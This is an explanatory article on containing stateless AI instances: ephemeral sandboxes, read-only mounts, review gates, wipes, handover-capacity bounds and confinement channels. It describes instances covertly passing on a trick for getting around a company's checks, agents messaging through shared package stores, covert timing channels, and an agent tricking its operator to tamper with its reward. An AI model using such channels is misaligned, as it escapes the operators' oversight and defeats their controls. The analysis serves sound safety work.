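# Ephemeral sandboxes and restricted write access as limits on what AI instances leave for their successors

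## What a stateless AI instance can leave behind, and four ways to limit it

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files and calling other software. Companies give agents work that takes hours or days, and some of that work outlasts any single run of the model. A running copy keeps nothing once it stops, so a later copy can continue the work only if the earlier one left something behind, usually a file. Engineers can limit what stays behind by destroying the workspace, denying the agent permission to write, or requiring a person to approve any permanent change. They often do this for ordinary reasons of security and tidiness, but the same restrictions matter for AI safety because an agent that can leave nothing for later copies should find it hard to pursue a goal across them. How far that holds depends on the details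 of storage.

An *instance* is one running copy of a model, working from its own context and with no memory of other copies. The *context* is the text the model receives as input: its instructions, the conversation so far, and the contents of files it has opened. A *session* is one continuous run of an instance on a task, from first prompt to shutdown, and a *successor* is a later instance that encounters what an earlier one left behind. All instances of a model share its *weights*, the learned numbers that define it. Only training changes the weights, so nothing an instance works out during a session changes the model its successors run on.

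A language model is stateless even within a single conversation. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request for text as independent and stateless. To continue even a knock-knock joke, software has to resend the earlier lines along with the new one. In an agent, this is done by the harness, the program around the model that runs the loop of prompts and actions. AI Hero, a site for software developers, describes the result as re-reading the conversation rather than remembering it. The context window limits how much text one request can hold, and large jobs exceed it. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as saying that each new session in a long project therefore "begins with no memory of what came before".

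*Quine* (2026), a system that runs agents as ordinary operating-system processes, sorts an agent's state by how long it lasts. The contents of the context window sit in process memory and vanish when the process ends. Environment variables, short named values that one process passes to the next, can carry a progress marker or a compressed summary to a direct descendant. Files persist, and any process with access can read them. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists what an interrupted coding agent loses at a reset unless the system has written it somewhere outside the model: temporary variables, hypotheses and partial plans.

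A *trace* is any change an instance makes outside itself that a successor can read, such as an accessible file, a commit (a saved change in a version-control system), a folder name or a post on a website. *Trace-based continuity* means that successive instances carry on one project through traces, without internal memory. Biologists call something similar stigmergy. The usual example is an ant that lays a chemical trail on its way home from food, which other ants follow and strengthen. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the equivalents among language-model agents: shared documents, code repositories, annotations and task queues. Agents do not need to intend to communicate for this to work. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) includes experiments in which simple learning agents learn from traces of their own earlier behaviour. *Conversable Complexity* (2026)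 points out that if nobody resets the environment, information can remain there after the agents that produced it are gone.

### A half-fixed fault

Suppose a company's billing program sometimes gets an invoice wrong by a cent, and on Monday the company asks an AI instance to fix it. The instance finds that the program rounds amounts twice, once when it converts currencies and again when it exports the invoice. It fixes the conversion, writes a test that exposes the faulty export, and saves a note that the conversion is fixed, the export still rounds, and the new test should be run after the export is changed. Then it shuts down. On Tuesday a second instance, with the same weights and an empty context, reads the note and finishes the job by fixing the export and running the test.

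This is a small *multi-session project*, meaning work that no single session completes and that depends on results from earlier sessions. The note is the obvious trace, but Monday's session also left the edited source file, the failing test, and probably some debris, such as a compiled copy of the old code or a package installed along the way. If someone deleted only the note, the Tuesday instance could still work out most of its contents from the edited file and the test.

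Developers set up this kind of handover on purpose. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude a directory of files that persists between sessions, and automatically adds an instruction to check it for earlier progress before doing anything else. Under the same instruction, Claude is to assume it will be interrupted, because a reset would erase whatever it had not recorded. For software projects, Anthropic recommends that the first session create a progress log and a checklist of features, and that every later session begin by reading both and end by updating the log. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* describes the goal as steady progress "across many sessions and many sandboxes", possibly over weeks.

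Handovers add overhead and are not always necessary. In work on long coding runs, an engineer at Anthropic cleared the context and started a fresh agent from a structured handoff, which kept an older Claude model from losing track of the task or stopping too early. The resets also made the system more complicated and added delay and more text to process. With Claude Opus 4.5, the engineer dropped them and ran the whole build as one continuous session, summarizing older context along the way. A limit that acts when a session ends can only interrupt work that has to continue in another session, so it would not affect a model that could fix both rounding errors on Monday without needing the note.

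### Four limits

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which an agent can run commands and change files without affecting the host machine. A *throwaway sandbox*, also called an ephemeral sandbox, is created by the operator for a single session or task and then destroyed. According to Agentic Software Engineering's *Sandboxing*, most sandboxes are ephemeral, and one drawback of starting clean is having to reinstall tools and dependencies.

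In its strict form, this limit deletes the billing project's edited file, test and note on Monday night. On Tuesday the new instance starts from the original program, with both errors in place. It may well find them again, but it gets no help from Monday's work. Other arrangements let some files survive. Docker's *Storage*, the manual for a widely used container system, explains that files in a container's own writable layer disappear with the container, while files in a volume, a store that Docker manages outside the container, remain. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* describes a temporary workspace that the software cleans up after the run, and snapshots that copy saved files into a new sandbox. If Monday's folder was on a volume, or if the operator took a snapshot, the note is still available on Tuesday.

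Work can also leave a sandbox through permitted channels. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps its event log outside its replaceable containers, so a new harness can resume from the last event after a crash. An agent there can also push commits from the sandbox to an external code repository. If the Monday instance had pushed its half-finished repair, destroying the container would have left a copy in the repository.

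A *read-only mount* is storage that an instance can read but not change. If the operator attaches the billing code this way, the Monday instance can read the program and diagnose both errors, but its attempt to save the repair fails. The folder never changes, so nothing needs deleting, and the Tuesday instance sees exactly what the Monday instance saw, including any advice the operator put there for both. OpenAI offers a read-only mode for an agent's memory files, in which a run can use earlier lessons but doesn't add its own.

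A read-only mount protects only the mounted storage. If the Monday instance copies the code to a writable scratch folder and repairs the copy, the repair and the note survive for as long as the scratch folder does. The mount therefore does little to limit what an instance leaves behind unless something else clears the other places the instance can write. Docker's *Bind mounts* warns that containers can write to a mounted host folder by default, and that the operator must ask for read-only access. Even then, on Linux kernels older than 5.12, any further storage mounted inside that folder stays writable.

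A *review gate* is a rule that a person must approve an instance's change before it is kept. Code-hosting sites usually do this through pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into the main version of a program. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* explains that when a repository requires reviews, a set number of people with write or admin permission must approve a pull request before anyone can merge it. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes an optional setting that cancels an approval when new commits arrive, which prevents an instance from getting one change approved and then substituting another.

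In the billing example, what survives now depends on a human reviewer. If the reviewer approves the half-finished repair, the test and the note, the Tuesday instance gets everything it needs. If the reviewer merges the code but removes the note, the instance gets less, though still a good deal. If the reviewer rejects the work because it is unfinished, the project appears to start over, but the rejected proposal normally stays on the code host with its files and discussion, where a successor with access can read it. Restricting what gets merged is therefore a weaker limit than restricting what is kept, which also requires the operator to delete or hide rejected proposals.

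*Wipe-after-task* is a policy of deleting everything written during a task except its approved output. An operator may use a throwaway sandbox to carry it out, but the policy also covers anything written elsewhere, such as in volumes and memory files. Its effect depends on what counts as a task. If "fix the billing error" is one task spread over two days, Tuesday's instance can use the note before the wipe deletes it. If each day's session is a separate task, the note is deleted on Monday night, and the repaired conversion stays only if somebody has approved it as output.

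A wipe also clears only the locations it is set to clear. OpenAI stores response records outside any sandbox for 30 days by default, and conversation objects have no such expiry. These records become traces only if a successor can read them, for example through a program that loads old conversations into new sessions. Information could also pass more slowly through training. If a developer trained a later model on logs of earlier sessions, some of their contents could reach successors through the weights, and deleting files would not remove them. OpenAI says it does not train on data sent through its API without the customer's explicit consent.

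| Limit | What it deletes or blocks | What it leaves open | Who decides what stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway sandbox | Files inside the sandbox, when the session or task ends | Volumes, snapshots, logs, and anything the instance sent out earlier | The operator, in advance, by choosing what to save or connect |
| Read-only mount | Any change to the mounted storage | Every other place the instance can write | The operator, by choosing the mounts and their contents |
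| Review gate | Changes that no person has approved | Whatever the reviewer lets through; often the rejected proposal as well | The reviewer, one change at a time |
| Wipe-after-task | Everything the task wrote, except approved output | Handovers within the task, the output itself, and places the wipe misses | Whoever defines the task and approves its output |

These four limits work in different ways, so they should not be ranked from weak to strong. The throwaway sandbox and wipe-after-task delete traces that already exist. Before the deletion, another instance may read a trace, or the instance that wrote it may copy it elsewhere. The read-only mount avoids this risk by preventing traces from being written, but it also prevents the repair that the company wanted. The review gate can let the repair through and hold back the rest, provided that the reviewer can tell the two apart.

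### Accidents, assignments and projects nobody assigned

Whether any of these limits works depends on which of three things one wants to stop.

Accidental leftovers are the simplest kind. For example, if a compiled copy of the old billing code is still in the folder from Monday, Tuesday's test may run against it by mistake and give a wrong result. No one planned this and nothing is trying to preserve the file, so a routine deletion that covers the right folder will remove it. Such leftovers can distort evaluations of AI systems as well as their everyday use. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the outcome of a test run as the final state of the environment. That state is informative only if the environment began in a known state. The US standards agency NIST mentions a "git history loophole" in SWE-bench, a test of software repair, and outsiders later used published logs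 to assess its effect on the rankings. Nothing suggests that an earlier instance left that history there, but files left by an earlier instance could do the same damage.

When the assigned project is the billing repair itself, the limit stops work that the operator wants done. The operator then has good reason to make an exception by saving a snapshot, approving the note or extending the task to Tuesday. If a long assigned project gets finished under throwaway sandboxes, that may show only that someone left a way to carry the work forward.

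The third case is a project that nobody assigned. Suppose the Monday instance discovers that the company's checks accept a change if one slow test is switched off, and adds a line about it to the note. The Tuesday instance uses the trick and records another. By Friday, several instances have together written a small manual for getting around the checks, which nobody requested. A limit that removes compiled files may remove this manual too. But instances that keep looking for a way to pass on their discoveries may find one the operator overlooked, especially a *shared service*, a system outside the sandbox that many sessions can reach, such as a package store or a code host. In 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages through a shared package store, according to Redwood Research and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*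 (2026). collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documents others doing so on the public internet.

Evidence about one of these cases transfers poorly to the others. Finding a clean folder after every run reveals little about what agents do once they have found a package store. Nor does a finished software project show much about whether agents would use the same channel for work the project's owners did not want. The two main questions are how much useful work the four limits prevent, and whether they restrict what successive instances can accomplish together or only move the traces somewhere else.

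## What theory says about how little needs to be left

### A cart with one bit

A single bit in the environment can make up for having no memory. *Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999) shows this with a toy delivery problem from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A cart on a track with five locations has to drive from the unloading point at one end to the loading point at the other, pick up a load and bring it back. It earns a reward only on its return. The cart can detect where it is on the track but not whether it is carrying anything.

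A memoryless policy picks each action from the current observation alone. A fixed policy of this kind fails here. Halfway along the track, the cart should go right if it is empty and left if it is full, but the observation is the same in both cases, so the policy sends the cart the same way every time.

Peshkin and colleagues added one external bit that the cart can set, clear and read. The cart sets the bit at the unloading point and drives right while it is set. It clears the bit at the loading point and drives left while it is clear, until it returns to the unloading point and collects the reward. The cart still has no internal memory, because each decision depends only on its location and the bit, but it now behaves optimally.

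Two learning algorithms found this policy without help. In 50 runs of 1,000 trials each, most runs settled on the shortest possible trip of nine steps, though a few found it and then lost it. The researchers then added a second loading point and a penalty for fetching the wrong load. One algorithm still came close to the best policy every time. The other did not, although it had the same bit, so an agent may not learn to use memory in the environment even when there is enough of it.

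Each further bit doubles the number of possible settings, so L bits have 2^L settings and ten bits have 1,024. A memoryless policy can choose a different action for each combination of observation and setting. With L writable bits, it can therefore respond to the same observation in up to 2^L ways, as if it had an internal memory with that many states. Peshkin and colleagues note that with enough bits, the best memoryless policy makes the agent as a whole behave optimally.

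An AI instance resembles the cart at one step of its trip. The weights supply a fixed policy, the context supplies the observation, and the presence or absence of an empty file can serve as the bit. However, successive AI instances have to interpret the file the same way without having practised, whereas the cart's algorithm learned what the bit meant along with the rest of its policy. The instances' identical weights make a shared interpretation more likely, and the file's name can explain what it means.

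### Traces that nobody meant to leave

The researchers added the cart's bit to serve as memory. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* studies environments with no such device. It defines an *artifact* as an observation which guarantees that the agent made some other particular observation earlier. In its example, a reader named Alice folds down the corner of a page when she stops reading. If she later finds a folded corner, she can be certain that she saw that page unfolded before.

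The paper's main result, the Artifact Reduction Theorem, uses *mutual information*, written I(X; Y), which measures how many bits knowing X tells one about Y on average. Take a history H containing m observations, among them an artifact and the earlier observation that it guarantees. Delete that earlier observation to get a shorter history H′. Then

I(next observation; H) = I(next observation; H′).

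The shorter history H′ is just as good as H for predicting what comes next. The proof splits the information in H into two parts: the information in H′, and whatever the deleted observation adds to it. The second part is zero because H′ still contains the artifact, which determines what the deleted observation was. Repeating the step for k artifacts removes k observations, provided that each artifact determines a different one. The failing test in the billing example is roughly this kind of artifact.

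For comparison, the paper constructs an *artifactless copy* of an environment. The copy has the same observations, actions, rewards and possible transitions, but different probabilities, so that no observation guarantees an earlier one. Formally, given an observation that was an artifact in the original environment, the probability of the earlier observation is at most 1 − ε, for some chosen ε between 0 and 1.

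This can serve as a formal model of a cleaned environment, but the definition rules out only certainty. With ε = 0.01, a folded corner can still be right 99 times in 100. If both answers to a yes-or-no question were equally likely beforehand, a trace with a 1% error rate still carries about 0.92 bits of information about the answer. A thorough wipe must meet the much stricter standard of making what the successor finds statistically independent of what earlier sessions did. An empty folder meets that standard only if it would have been empty whatever those sessions did.

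The experiments measured how much internal memory a trace can replace. Simulated agents learned to find a hidden goal on a 13-by-13 grid. Each cell was marked with a faint random speckle, and the agents observed only the cells around them. Reaching the goal earned one point and sent the agent back to the start. The researchers varied the agents' capacity, measured as the number of adjustable weights per action, and ran every combination 30 times.

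Agents with 16 weights averaged 6,467 points on a grid with the shortest path drawn in, but 184 on a bare grid. Agents with 64 weights averaged 1,921 on the bare grid. The bare-grid average did not pass that of the 16-weight agents with a path until agents had 256 weights, when it reached 6,842.

This is not very surprising, because a route drawn to the goal shows the agent where to go. But less helpful marks also worked. Agents with 256 weights averaged 8,292 points when the grid showed a path made by random wandering, and 7,657 when it showed a scatter of geometric shapes. Both groups outscored agents with 400 weights on the bare grid, which averaged 6,434. No agent could alter these marks, so an environment that is read-only to the agent can still serve some of the functions of memory, though it holds only what somebody else put there.

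One experiment came closer to accidental leftovers. As the agent moved, a trail automatically appeared behind it and slowly faded. Agents with 256 weights averaged 7,599 points with their own trail, again significantly more than 400-weight agents on the bare grid. This evidence is weaker because the comparison reached significance at only one size, and the 400-weight agents happened to do slightly worse on the bare grid than the 256-weight ones, which makes the trail's benefit look larger. Compared with 256-weight agents on the bare grid, those with a trail scored about 11% higher.

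These agents were rewarded only for reaching the goal, not for following or leaving a trail, and nobody designed them to use paths as memory. But they kept their learned weights from one trip to the next, so the trail added to a memory they already had. An AI instance starts without such a memory and depends on the trace for everything specific to the project.

### Counting the bits in a handover

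*Handoff capacity* is the largest amount of information, in bits, that one session can pass to the next. A short derivation shows what it limits. Let H be the history of Monday's session, M everything from that session that Tuesday's instance can read, and A what Tuesday's instance does. Hold the task and the weights fixed. Suppose that M can take at most 2^b different forms and that Tuesday's instance can learn about H only through M. Then

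I(H; A) ≤ I(H; M) ≤ b.

The first inequality is the standard data-processing inequality, which says that processing a message cannot add information about the history that produced it. Tuesday's instance may reason about the note for hours, or make random choices, but it will still have no more information about Monday than the note contained. The second inequality follows from counting. A message with 2^b possible forms carries at most b bits, and it carries that many only if all the forms are equally likely and the history determines which one appears.

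*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies the same reasoning to leaks from a manipulated agent. A filter converts each message the agent sends into one of D permitted messages or one extra value. Each message then carries at most log₂(D + 1) bits, however the model composes it. An operator could use the same kind of filter on what one session leaves for the next.

After a perfect wipe, M has only one possible form, so b = 0 and Tuesday's instance behaves the same whatever Monday's did. If Monday's instance can leave one file and choose its name from a list of 16, the capacity is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If it can also leave no file, there are 17 possibilities and the capacity rises to 4.09 bits, because the absence of a file also conveys information. Even an empty folder can hold about 40 words of English in its name, since common Linux file systems allow names of up to 255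 bytes. That is 255 × 8 = 2,040 bits, minus a few because names cannot contain certain characters.

Ordinary notes can hold far more. Guo and Guo (2026) show in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* that a note of up to B tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) can carry at most (B + 1) × log₂ V bits, where V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. That is about 17 bits per token, so a 1,000-token progress note could carry about 17,000 bits.

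### Traces that replace each other and traces that pile up

How much information can build up over many sessions depends largely on whether each session overwrites the last message or adds to it. If there is only one slot of b bits, the hundredth instance can receive at most b bits about the 99 sessions before it. If every session adds a b-bit message and nothing deletes the old ones, it can receive up to 99b bits. That is 396 bits if each message is a choice among 16 file names, and 201,960 bits, or about 25 kilobytes, if each is a full-length folder name.

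Storage that can grow also lets a model perform more kinds of computation. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) starts from the fact that a deterministic model with inputs of bounded length is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that cannot perform many computations. With an external memory that it can read and write, the model can in principle carry out any algorithm.

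Schuurmans showed that Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, when given an external memory, can carry out any computation that a computer can. The proof had the model simulate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, of a type already known to be universal. In each cycle, the model received one prompt from the memory, and its output changed one stored symbol, moved a position marker by one place and specified the next prompt. Each call was in effect a fresh instance doing one small piece of work, and the weights never changed. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that a model confined to its context window has the computing power of a machine with about that much memory. A series of sessions can get past that limit by using stored traces.

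A single overwritten slot is weaker than growing storage, but it can still support difficult computations. Cai and Furst studied relays of small computations, now called *bottleneck machines*. Each stage receives the original problem, its own stage number and a small, fixed number of bits from the stage before. Vollmer's *A Generalized Quantifier Concept in Computational Complexity Theory* sketches a proof that such relays can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In the proof, each stage passes on one of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, which takes seven bits. The idea goes back to a theorem Barrington proved in the 1980s. *Computation with Large Advice* (2023) explains that Barrington's programs have at most five states at each stage and that their power came as a surprise.

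These relays need many stages to keep their handovers so small. *Branching-time model checking of one-counter processes* (2009) defines them so that the number of stages can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A relay with 40-bit stage numbers would take about a trillion sessions. Each stage also needs an intact copy of the problem and its correct stage number, which a read-only mount and a run counter would provide. A seven-bit cap on the handover therefore rules out none of these problems in principle, though a project that needs a trillion sessions is not feasible in practice.

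Language models also lose information when they rewrite their own notes. Guo and Guo gave models a log of permissions granted, withdrawn and restored, then asked whether a given service was currently allowed to act. In one setup, Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, kept a ledger of the current state and rewrote it every 16 events. After 256 events, its answers were no better than chance. The final ledgers mentioned the permission in question in only 8 of 80 cases, even though they used just 171 of the 256 tokens allowed. The permission was usually missing because the model had dropped entries it treated as inactive and could not recover them.

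The same model read 35,743 out of 35,744 single log lines correctly. When ordinary code applied those readings to a stored table, accuracy at 256 events was 80%. Stronger models may keep better ledgers, but capacity is only an upper limit, and a relay can fall far short of it through bad note-taking.

Traces that pile up have a different weakness when a wipe is patchy. Suppose that m notes alternately switch a setting on and off, and that b of them survive a clean-up that ignored their order. Guo and Guo prove that anyone trying to work out the current setting from the survivors will be wrong with probability at least 1/2 − b/(m − 1). With 101 notes and 10 survivors, that is at least 40%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. But if the notes all describe the same trick for getting past the company's checks, one surviving copy is enough. Patchy wiping should therefore do much more to disrupt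 a project whose state keeps changing than to suppress lasting know-how.

### What a small capacity still allows

The inequality I(H; A) ≤ b limits how much Tuesday's actions can depend on Monday's history, but not how long, skilful or harmful those actions can be. If every instance can produce the same 16 detailed plans from its weights, four bits are enough to select one, even if each runs to thousands of words. In the billing project, one bit meaning "conversion fixed, export not" would save the successor much of the diagnosis, since it already knows how to repair a rounding error.

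Whether the data a pointer selects counts towards b depends on where that data came from. Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, imagine a history of N unrelated blocks of k bits each. An agent keeps B bits of this history. One block is then chosen at random, and the agent must reproduce it. Its chance of success is at most B/(Nk) + 1/k. With 100 blocks of 1,000 bits and room for 10,000 bits, this limit is about 10%. If the agent instead keeps short labels and the full blocks remain in storage, it can succeed every time.

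The labels are small, but a successor that can open the stored blocks has received the blocks as well, so all of them belong in M. A pointer to something in the shared weights, or to a public web page older than the project, adds only its own few bits, because its target contains nothing about Monday.

Even with b = 0, two instances may do the same thing. Given the same weights, task and starting files, Tuesday's instance may find the same fault as Monday's and choose the same repair, even a mistaken one. Their actions match because they have the same causes, so the mutual information between those actions is still zero when the task and weights are held fixed. If an unwanted aim comes from the weights or the task, a perfect wipe won't remove it. Instances might even settle on the same place to leave messages without communicating, since each can consider where a copy of itself would look.

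A wipe destroys anything a successor cannot easily work out again. That includes the result of a long search or a lucky accident, and facts about the outside world, such as which slow test the company's checks don't need.

The bound is also an average. A flag that an instance raises in only one session out of a million carries almost no information when averaged over all sessions, about 0.00002 of a bit. But a successor that finds the flag raised can narrow down what happened by a factor of a million, which is worth about 20 bits. A very low average would therefore offer little reassurance if the flag means that monitoring is switched off.

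### Confinement and its channels

The calculation assumes that M includes every route from one session to the next, a requirement computer scientists have struggled with for half a century. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it does not pass the data to the program's owner. For AI instances, the sender is an earlier session and the receiver is a later one. The operator usually controls both, so it can also block a channel at the reading end.

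Lampson first requires a confined program to be memoryless, meaning that it must not preserve information within itself from one call to the next. A language model with fixed weights already meets this requirement. Lampson then considers total isolation, which forbids a confined program to call any other program. This would be sufficient, but Lampson judges it quite impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. An agent under total isolation could not install a package, search the web or push a commit.

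The more workable rule is transitivity, under which a confined program may call another program if that program is trusted or also confined. The supervisor, the software that runs everything else, cannot itself be confined, so it always has to be trusted. For an agent, at least the host machine and the harness have to be trusted. Supposedly separate sandboxes break this rule when they can all write to and read from the same package store, as in the 2026 incidents.

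Lampson sorts possible leaks into three types of channel. *Storage channels* are places maintained by the system where a confined program can write and someone else can read, immediately or later. For example, an agent could leave a note in a shared build cache. In one of Lampson's cases, an outsider reads a temporary file before the system destroys it. Throwaway sandboxes have the same weakness.

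Some systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. On these systems, a program with read-only access can signal by opening and closing the file, and a second program can detect the signal by trying to open the file for writing. Lampson describes how to send a steady stream of bits this way with three files. Read access can therefore serve as a slow form of writing, as long as both programs are running at the same time.

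*Legitimate channels* carry output that the program is supposed to produce. In Lampson's example, a program could encode information in the bill for its service. Restricting the bill's format cuts the leak to a few bits or a few tens of bits, but eliminating it is much harder. An agent's final report and a merged commit are both legitimate channels.

A *covert channel* carries information through something that wasn't meant to carry it. For example, a program can alternate between heavy computing and idling, and another program on the same machine can read the pattern from changes in its own speed. Two agent sessions that share a processor could do this. Once a session has ended, it can no longer slow anything down, so a later instance would find nothing unless some effect lingered, such as a cache that makes a repeated build finish sooner. But if sessions overlap, each could pass the message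 to the next.

Lampson thought that storage channels are fairly easy to block once found, and that the hard part is identifying every kind of storage the system provides. For the legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposes masking, meaning that the caller determines everything that goes into them. An operator could, for instance, fix the exact form of an agent's report and make every run last the same amount of time. Lampson warns that enforcement may take a lot of resources, and suggests limiting the capacity of the covert channels as a less demanding alternative for a customer who can tolerate some leakage.

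The US Defense Department adopted a version of this less demanding approach in its 1985 Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. According to Proctor and Neumann's *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (1992), the Orange Book requires systems in security class B2 and above to have no covert storage channel faster than one bit per second, and to be able to record the use of any channel faster than a tenth of a bit per second.

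Proctor and Neumann object that a slow channel delays a leak but doesn't prevent it. In one of their examples, a channel carries a thousandth of a bit per second and gets a quarter of its bits wrong. A sender who repeats the answer to a yes-or-no question over that channel can convey it with 99% confidence in about five hours.

The objection has some force for agents that work for hours. At a tenth of a bit per second, an agent could send 2,880 bits in eight hours, more than the longest folder name holds. Proctor and Neumann do accept slow channels where the information loses its value before it arrives. A note about Monday's build might therefore be harmless by Friday, but a general method for passing the company's checks would keep its value much longer.

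The Orange Book also contains a precursor of wiping, called *object reuse*. Before a system assigns storage to a new user or program, it must revoke all permissions to the information already there. The new user or program must not be able to access anything that an earlier user's actions produced, even in encrypted form. The system can leave old data in place until just before it reassigns the storage.

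Wipe-after-task goes further than the Orange Book's object reuse rule, which applies only to storage that its previous user has released. Under that rule, a project could keep its files indefinitely by never releasing them. The rule was also meant to protect one user's secrets from the next user, who might be an enemy, whereas an operator who wipes after each task may be worried that the earlier and later instances would cooperate.

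### How much a project needs

None of these results shows how many bits a real project requires. The closest figure comes from Guo and Guo's permissions benchmark, where the smallest sufficient record of the current state takes 110 to 281 bits. A 255-byte folder name could hold seven records of the larger size. In practice, the models needed much longer records, about twenty tokens for each item in the state. A software project also has many more kinds of state than a table of permissions.

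Aaronson (2025), in *Ryan Williams strikes again*, reports a proof by Williams that any calculation a standard abstract computer can do in t steps can also be done with memory close to √t. A trillion-step calculation could therefore be done with on the order of a million units of memory. A paused calculation can resume from the contents of its memory, so a series of sessions would not have to hand over more than that. The method saves memory by recomputing results instead of storing them, which can take far longer.

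A successor can recompute what its predecessor learned only if all the inputs are still available. If an instance interviewed a customer or waited a week for a test result, recomputing can't recover what it learned. In the billing project, the Tuesday instance might need zero bits of handover if it can find both faults in an hour, or several pages if the diagnosis depended on a conversation with the accounts department. How much a successor loses by starting clean depends on what its predecessor found out and how hard that is to find again, so the loss has to be measured on actual projects.

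## The safety case for wiping and for read-only memory, and the objections

### Starting every task from the same state

The proposal to make AI systems forget for safety is older than language-model agents. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, considered a future in which AI systems can rapidly improve themselves, nobody can read what they contain, and commercial pressure ensures that people use them anyway. Drexler wanted to get superhuman problem-solving from such systems without producing an agent that knows a lot about the world and makes long-range plans.

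The method separates the ability to learn from the things learned. Developers first have an AI system shrink a general learner to the shortest description that still learns well (its minimum description length, or MDL). This removes vocabulary and historical facts, because they take up space and the learner can acquire them later. Developers then teach each copy one narrow subject and control what other information reaches it.

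A system could also gradually learn a lot from its tasks, for example about the hundreds of customers it designs parts for. Drexler therefore adds *checkpoint and restart*, in which the operator loads the same saved copy of the system's state (the checkpoint) before every task, so that nothing carries over from one task to the next. Drexler notes that this is also good engineering practice, because a system with a fixed starting state behaves consistently and is easier to debug.

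An AI instance already restarts in this way, since its weights stay fixed and its context starts empty. A throwaway sandbox resets its workspace too. But a modern language model restarts with broad knowledge of people, politics and computer systems, which Drexler's distillation step would have stripped out. Wiping can keep an instance from learning one company's habits, but it doesn't remove this broader knowledge. Drexler concedes that even for distilled systems, the techniques "cannot ensure safety", because people could combine narrow, safe parts into a system with unrestricted abilities.

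Forgetting also makes an agent less useful. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, compares an agent without memory to an office worker with dense anterograde amnesia, a rare condition in which a person keeps old knowledge but can't learn anything new. Such a worker could do simple tasks from written instructions, but would never learn about the common errors and special cases that colleagues discover on the job. Supervisors could write longer instructions, as agent developers already do, but Herd reports that developers find this maddening. An agent without memory also has to work out each solution again whenever it needs it, and may not find it the second time.

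Herd concludes that agents able to learn on the job will have a large economic advantage, and expects developers to build them. At the time, Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory, but products such as Anthropic's memory tool now let agents do so. Giving the same agents the same work with and without memory would show how large the advantage is.

Drexler's report partly addresses the loss of learning with a more relaxed policy, under which the system keeps finished products such as theorems, circuits or mechanical designs. In Drexler's engineering example, a component called the curator stores designs that are new and perform well, and later tasks can draw on this catalogue. Saving each design in a compact standard form reduces the other information it can carry. In the billing project, this would mean keeping the repaired code and the test but discarding the free-text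 note. The compromise suits work whose results have a standard form, but much of what Herd's office worker fails to learn, such as which two fields people tend to swap, has no such form.

Even an *oracle AI*, a system that acts only by answering questions, can influence later instances after a reset. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined ways of controlling an oracle in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) and found that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. A reset after each answer erases the oracle's memory of the conversation but not the questioner's. The questioner may quote the answer in a follow-up question, or act on it in ways that shape what people ask next. In the handover calculation, people's memories and notes are part of M, and no operator can wipe those.

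In a later essay, Drexler applied a similar idea to groups of AI systems that might collude to deceive people. Collusion is easier when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others did, because they can then reward cooperation and punish betrayal. A fixed model that starts each problem with no memory of earlier ones makes what Drexler calls history-blind decisions, so it has no past behavior to reward or punish. But similar objectives also make collusion easier, and successive instances of one model share the same weights. An operator worried about collusion would therefore do well to have a different model check the work in addition to wiping the sandbox.

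Critics replied that very capable systems would find a way to cooperate if they all benefited. Drexler answered that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem. One critic agreed that a formal proof was unlikely to appear, and the dispute remains conceptual.

### Removing the motive and keeping the memory

A wipe removes the means of carrying on a long project. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) that keeps its memory but has no reason to start such a project. BoMAI is a mathematical design that would need far too much computation to run.

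The agent's computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. An *episode* is a fixed number m of these exchanges. If the operator presses the button to open the room's only door early, the computer ends the episode and gives a reward of 0 for every remaining exchange before the door opens. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode.

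Before each episode, the agent uses its entire history to find the most probable model of how the world works. It then chooses its actions to maximize the expected value of

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m,

where the r's are the rewards of the current episode alone. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions instead. This happens less and less often as the agent has less to learn from it.

Suppose a convincing answer to the operator's question would earn the agent 7 points in the current episode. The agent could instead talk the operator into running a program outside the room, which would earn it only 6.5 points now but secure full marks in the next hundred episodes. An agent that counted all future rewards would persuade the operator to run the program. BoMAI counts only rewards from the current episode, so it gives the convincing answer. Its words can affect the outside world only after it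 has received every reward it is trying to maximize.

The design has a gap, which Cohen and colleagues try to close. The agent might model its reward as whatever number the computer's memory holds, rather than the number the operator typed. The two models fit the evidence equally well if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. An agent with the first model might try to trick the operator into setting off something outside that would alter the stored number.

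The researchers favour the harmless model by multiplying each world-model's starting weight by β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the amount of memory the model uses to simulate events during an episode. With β = 1/2, ten extra units of memory cut a model's weight by a factor of 1,024. A model that simulates only the room should need less memory than one that also tracks the outside world, so the penalty should favour it.

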